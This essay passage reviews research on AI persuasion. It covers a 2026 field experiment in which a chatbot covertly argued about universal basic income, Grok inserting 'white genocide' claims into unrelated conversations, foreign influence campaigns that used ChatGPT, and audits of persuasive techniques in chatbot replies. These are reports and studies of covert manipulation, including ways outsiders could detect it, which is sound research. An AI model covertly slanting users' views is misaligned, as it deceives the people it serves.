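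Mercier and Heintz cite historical studies in which older scientists were barely slower than younger ones to accept new theories, and nearly everyone eventually accepted them. These findings count against the physicist Max Planck's view that new theories win only when their opponents die, which would be a serious problem for the argumentative theory if it were true. Geologists developed plate tectonics, the successor to Wegener's theory of continental drift, in the mid-1960s. It was in textbooks by the early 1970s, and by the end of that decade close to 90 per cent of a sample of American geologists considered it established. Mathematicians were quick to accept Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, although it wrecked a research programme central to their field.

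Gödel's theorem is the clearest case, because any competent mathematician could check the proof. It is harder to tell what changed geologists' minds. Some may have followed prestigious colleagues, or noticed which views helped people get jobs. Others may have been privately convinced for years and kept quiet to protect their reputations.

Mercier and Heintz acknowledge this difficulty, but answer that scientists have to work with a new theory, which they could hardly do without understanding the arguments for it, and that many who changed sides said arguments had persuaded them. This makes pure imitation unlikely. But a geologist who switched for the sake of her career would also have learned the arguments afterwards, and would probably prefer to remember that the evidence had convinced her. Historians also tend to study theories that won, so it is not surprising that most scientists in their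 studies ended up accepting those theories.

Scientists also have advantages that voters lack. They share many premises, agree in advance that certain experiments will count as evidence, and can lose their reputations by defending a bad argument.

### A chatbot that argued quietly

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company could do the same more discreetly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well such covert persuasion would work.

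Researchers built a chatbot platform resembling ChatGPT and emailed invitations to almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of the 4,423 who enrolled, 3,160 stayed active enough to take part. After giving these participants four weeks to get used to the platform, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups.

| Group | People | During the next eight weeks | In the final survey |
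|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet persuasion | 1,422 | The chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income when the subject fitted | A chat about something unrelated |
| Open persuasion | 632 | An ordinary chatbot | One conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view |
| Comparison | 1,106 | An ordinary chatbot | A chat about something unrelated |

Universal basic income is a regular payment from the government to everyone, whether or not they work. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it fits naturally into conversations about jobs and money. AI companies might also have a motive to promote it, as a remedy for unemployment caused by AI. The quiet chatbot had instructions to add one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation, and to leave the subject alone if there was no natural opening. Participants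 earned $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations.

Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much answers vary). The 95 per cent confidence interval just reached zero. The single open conversation moved them by about half a point, or 0.36 standard deviations. When the answers were treated as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, they shifted by 1 percentage point after quiet persuasion, which was too small to distinguish from chance, and by 21 points after the open conversation.

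Before the study, each model had proved persuasive enough to change other people's views on basic income by more than half a standard deviation in one conversation. When the researchers paid participants to discuss social media, models with a similar instruction to promote it also changed participants' views, and some of that effect remained three weeks later.

### How much persuasion people received

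The quiet chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of its conversations, or just over two conversations per person in eight weeks. Four in ten participants never encountered a mention. After five weeks only a third had encountered one, so the researchers tried to create more openings by giving everyone an economics news story and suggested questions about money.

The rarity of arguments explains only part of the gap. Being in the quiet group raised a person's chance of receiving at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those who received an argument because of their group, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

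The amount of text doesn't fully explain the remaining difference either. The sentences naming basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical quiet conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Two or so quiet conversations would total roughly 120 words. If persuasion depended only on the number of words, the quiet group should have moved more than half as far as the open group, but it moved a tenth as far.

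Attention probably accounts for some of the difference. Someone who has asked for help with a household budget has little reason to consider a sentence about basic income, and the chatbot can't answer an objection she doesn't voice. In the open conversation, the policy was the subject, and the chatbot could reply to objections.

The tenfold gap is partly due to timing, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the quiet arguments were weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was 0.14, twice the figure for the whole group. This comparison is only suggestive, because these people differed from the rest in what they chose to talk about. But in earlier trials only about a third of the effect remained after a month, and the same decay would reduce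 the open conversation's effect from 0.36 to about 0.12. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later, but dropped it because the quiet effect was so small.

Velez and colleagues also found that people whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations (1.87 against 0.78) but were no more persuaded. This is weak evidence about whether more conversations would persuade people more, because the margin of error was larger than the average effect and the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

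This is roughly what the argumentative theory predicts for a weak argument that nobody discusses. But the experiment didn't vary the quality of the arguments, so it can't show whether participants judged them well.

### What users noticed

People in the quiet group were slightly more likely than the comparison group to say that the platform was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they did not trust it less or send noticeably fewer messages. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade users undetected, since arguing harder would drive them away. Outsiders could also catch the company by regularly sending the chatbot the same questions and comparing the answers.

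However, people can notice an attempt to persuade them and still be persuaded. Participants in the open conversation easily recognised that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, yet their views shifted ten times as much as those of the quiet group. The quiet group's views shifted less mainly because the participants encountered so little argument and were thinking about other things when they did.

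The effect in this study might have been even smaller on a more divisive issue or without payments for using the platform. It might have been larger if a determined company had done more than add a paragraph to a chatbot's instructions, for example by training the model to persuade. Another limitation is that the participants knew they were in a study and might come across persuasive material.

### Where are the effects?

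Hackenburg and Tappin's team warned in 2025 that people might not choose to have long political discussions with AI outside a paid survey. The communication researcher Felix Simon considers this the main obstacle. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Generating a chatbot's messages costs almost nothing, so most of that money must go on reaching people.

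Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found none. A few campaigns had sent voters text messages from chatbots. In one campaign, 1.7 per cent of the voters replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those kept chatting for an hour or more. If that campaign had texted 100,000 people, about 1,700 would have replied. Even if one in 25 of them changed their vote, as in the American voter trial, the campaign would have gained only 68 votes.

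This is Tadepalli's best evidence, because it shows where the persuasion stopped. His evidence from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90 per cent of that, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. But there was never much reason to expect an AI-generated advertisement to persuade like a conversation, and many other things also moved voters that autumn.

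He also points to covert foreign campaigns that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five campaigns scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. That report dates from 2024, however, so it describes the work of much weaker models than today's.

A common reply is that nobody has measured properly. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, also doubts that AI now out-persuades professionals outside the lab. But Linch says we understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity, and counts building relationships and shaping attention as persuasion. Trials of single conversations and searches for late election swings would miss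 most of that.

The absence of visible effects is evidence against them only to the extent that we would expect to notice them. Somebody would have noticed if chatbots had shifted the midterm vote by 20 points, but a 1-point shift would be invisible in polls that missed by four. Velez and colleagues needed random assignment and 2,566 respondents to detect their small effect. They point out that an effect of that size could matter in a close election, though it would have to be very close. If one voter in ten used such a chatbot, a 1-point shift among them would change the overall result by a tenth of a point.

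So Simon and Tadepalli are probably right that AI has not yet changed the minds of many people who weren't looking for its opinion. Their argument is weaker for people who ask a chatbot a question.

### Arguments that nobody asked for

The quiet chatbot had to wait for a chance to bring up basic income. A chatbot that slants its answers to questions people already ask doesn't have to wait, because everyone who asks is already paying attention to the subject and receives the argument.

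Chatbots give reasons in their answers even when nobody has told them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) turned 40 popular Reddit posts about politics, marketing, mental health and general explanations into opening questions. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five AI models, using a language model to play the user in 15 styles, from argumentative to emotional. They told the AI to be persuasive in half the conversations and gave it only minimal instructions in the rest.

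The models used at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, even without instructions to persuade. The most common was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 69 per cent of the models' replies, compared with 23 per cent of the most popular human replies to the same Reddit posts. People relied more on negative emotions and on their own experience than the models did. In conversations about mental health, the models offered encouragement more than twice as often as they did overall.

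The near-perfect total is less alarming than it seems, because the researchers' list of 40 techniques includes encouragement and logical argument, and it would be hard to give useful advice without using any technique on the list. The audit also couldn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, because the users were simulated.

Chatbots routinely give people reasons, and the argumentative theory predicts that people will take such messages seriously. A person who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job gets reasons, usually from one source and often about matters she can't easily check. If those reasons consistently favor one side, they may influence her without her ever having a conversation she would call persuasion.

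### How many people talk politics with a chatbot

Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8 per cent of American adults were using chatbots for election information, most of them to learn about candidates or issues. That amounts to roughly 20 million people. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults in mid-October (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026).

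Records of conversations show how much chatbot use is political. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis by the newsletter Free Systems, used data that the AI company Anthropic had released about its chatbot Claude. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) examined 250,000 conversations from one week in September, and the company's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) covers Election Day.

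| American conversations | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude, mainly about politics or public records | April and May | About 0.5% |
| With Claude, touching on politics, public policy or social issues | Late September | 5.75% |
| With Claude, about elections or voting | Late September | 0.51% |
| With Claude, asking whom or what to vote for | Late September | 0.01% |
| With Claude, about elections or voting | Election Day | More than 5% |
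| On the field experiment's platform, about the midterms | August and September | 0.7% |

On an ordinary day, a chatbot has few chances to influence anyone's vote. In the September sample, only about 25 of the 250,000 conversations asked for a recommendation. But interest rises sharply when people have a decision to make. The share of conversations about elections was about ten times higher on Election Day than in September. Earlier in the year, primaries raised the share of political conversations by about 20 per cent in the states that held them, compared with states that voted later. All these figures except those in the last row come from one company's users, who may not be typical.

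*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that only 3 per cent of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half ended in an explanation. The low share of advice does not rule out persuasion, because factual information was what persuaded people in the trials. A reader of the analysis commented that voters presumably ask about things they are unsure of, so an answer they sought may influence them more than one researchers showed them. Velez and colleagues expect the opposite, because people who raise politics with a chatbot tend to be politically engaged and hard to persuade.

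Both could be right about different elections. An engaged voter has usually made up her mind about the president but may never have heard of the candidates for county judge. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported that some voters were using AI to research their ballots and choose candidates. Anthropic found that requests for help comparing or picking choices were far more common for judicial races, ballot measures and other low-profile contests. Kalla and Broockman had found that ordinary campaigns persuade people better on ballot measures too. In such contests, a voter may have no party label to guide her and is less likely to have heard anything the chatbot left out.
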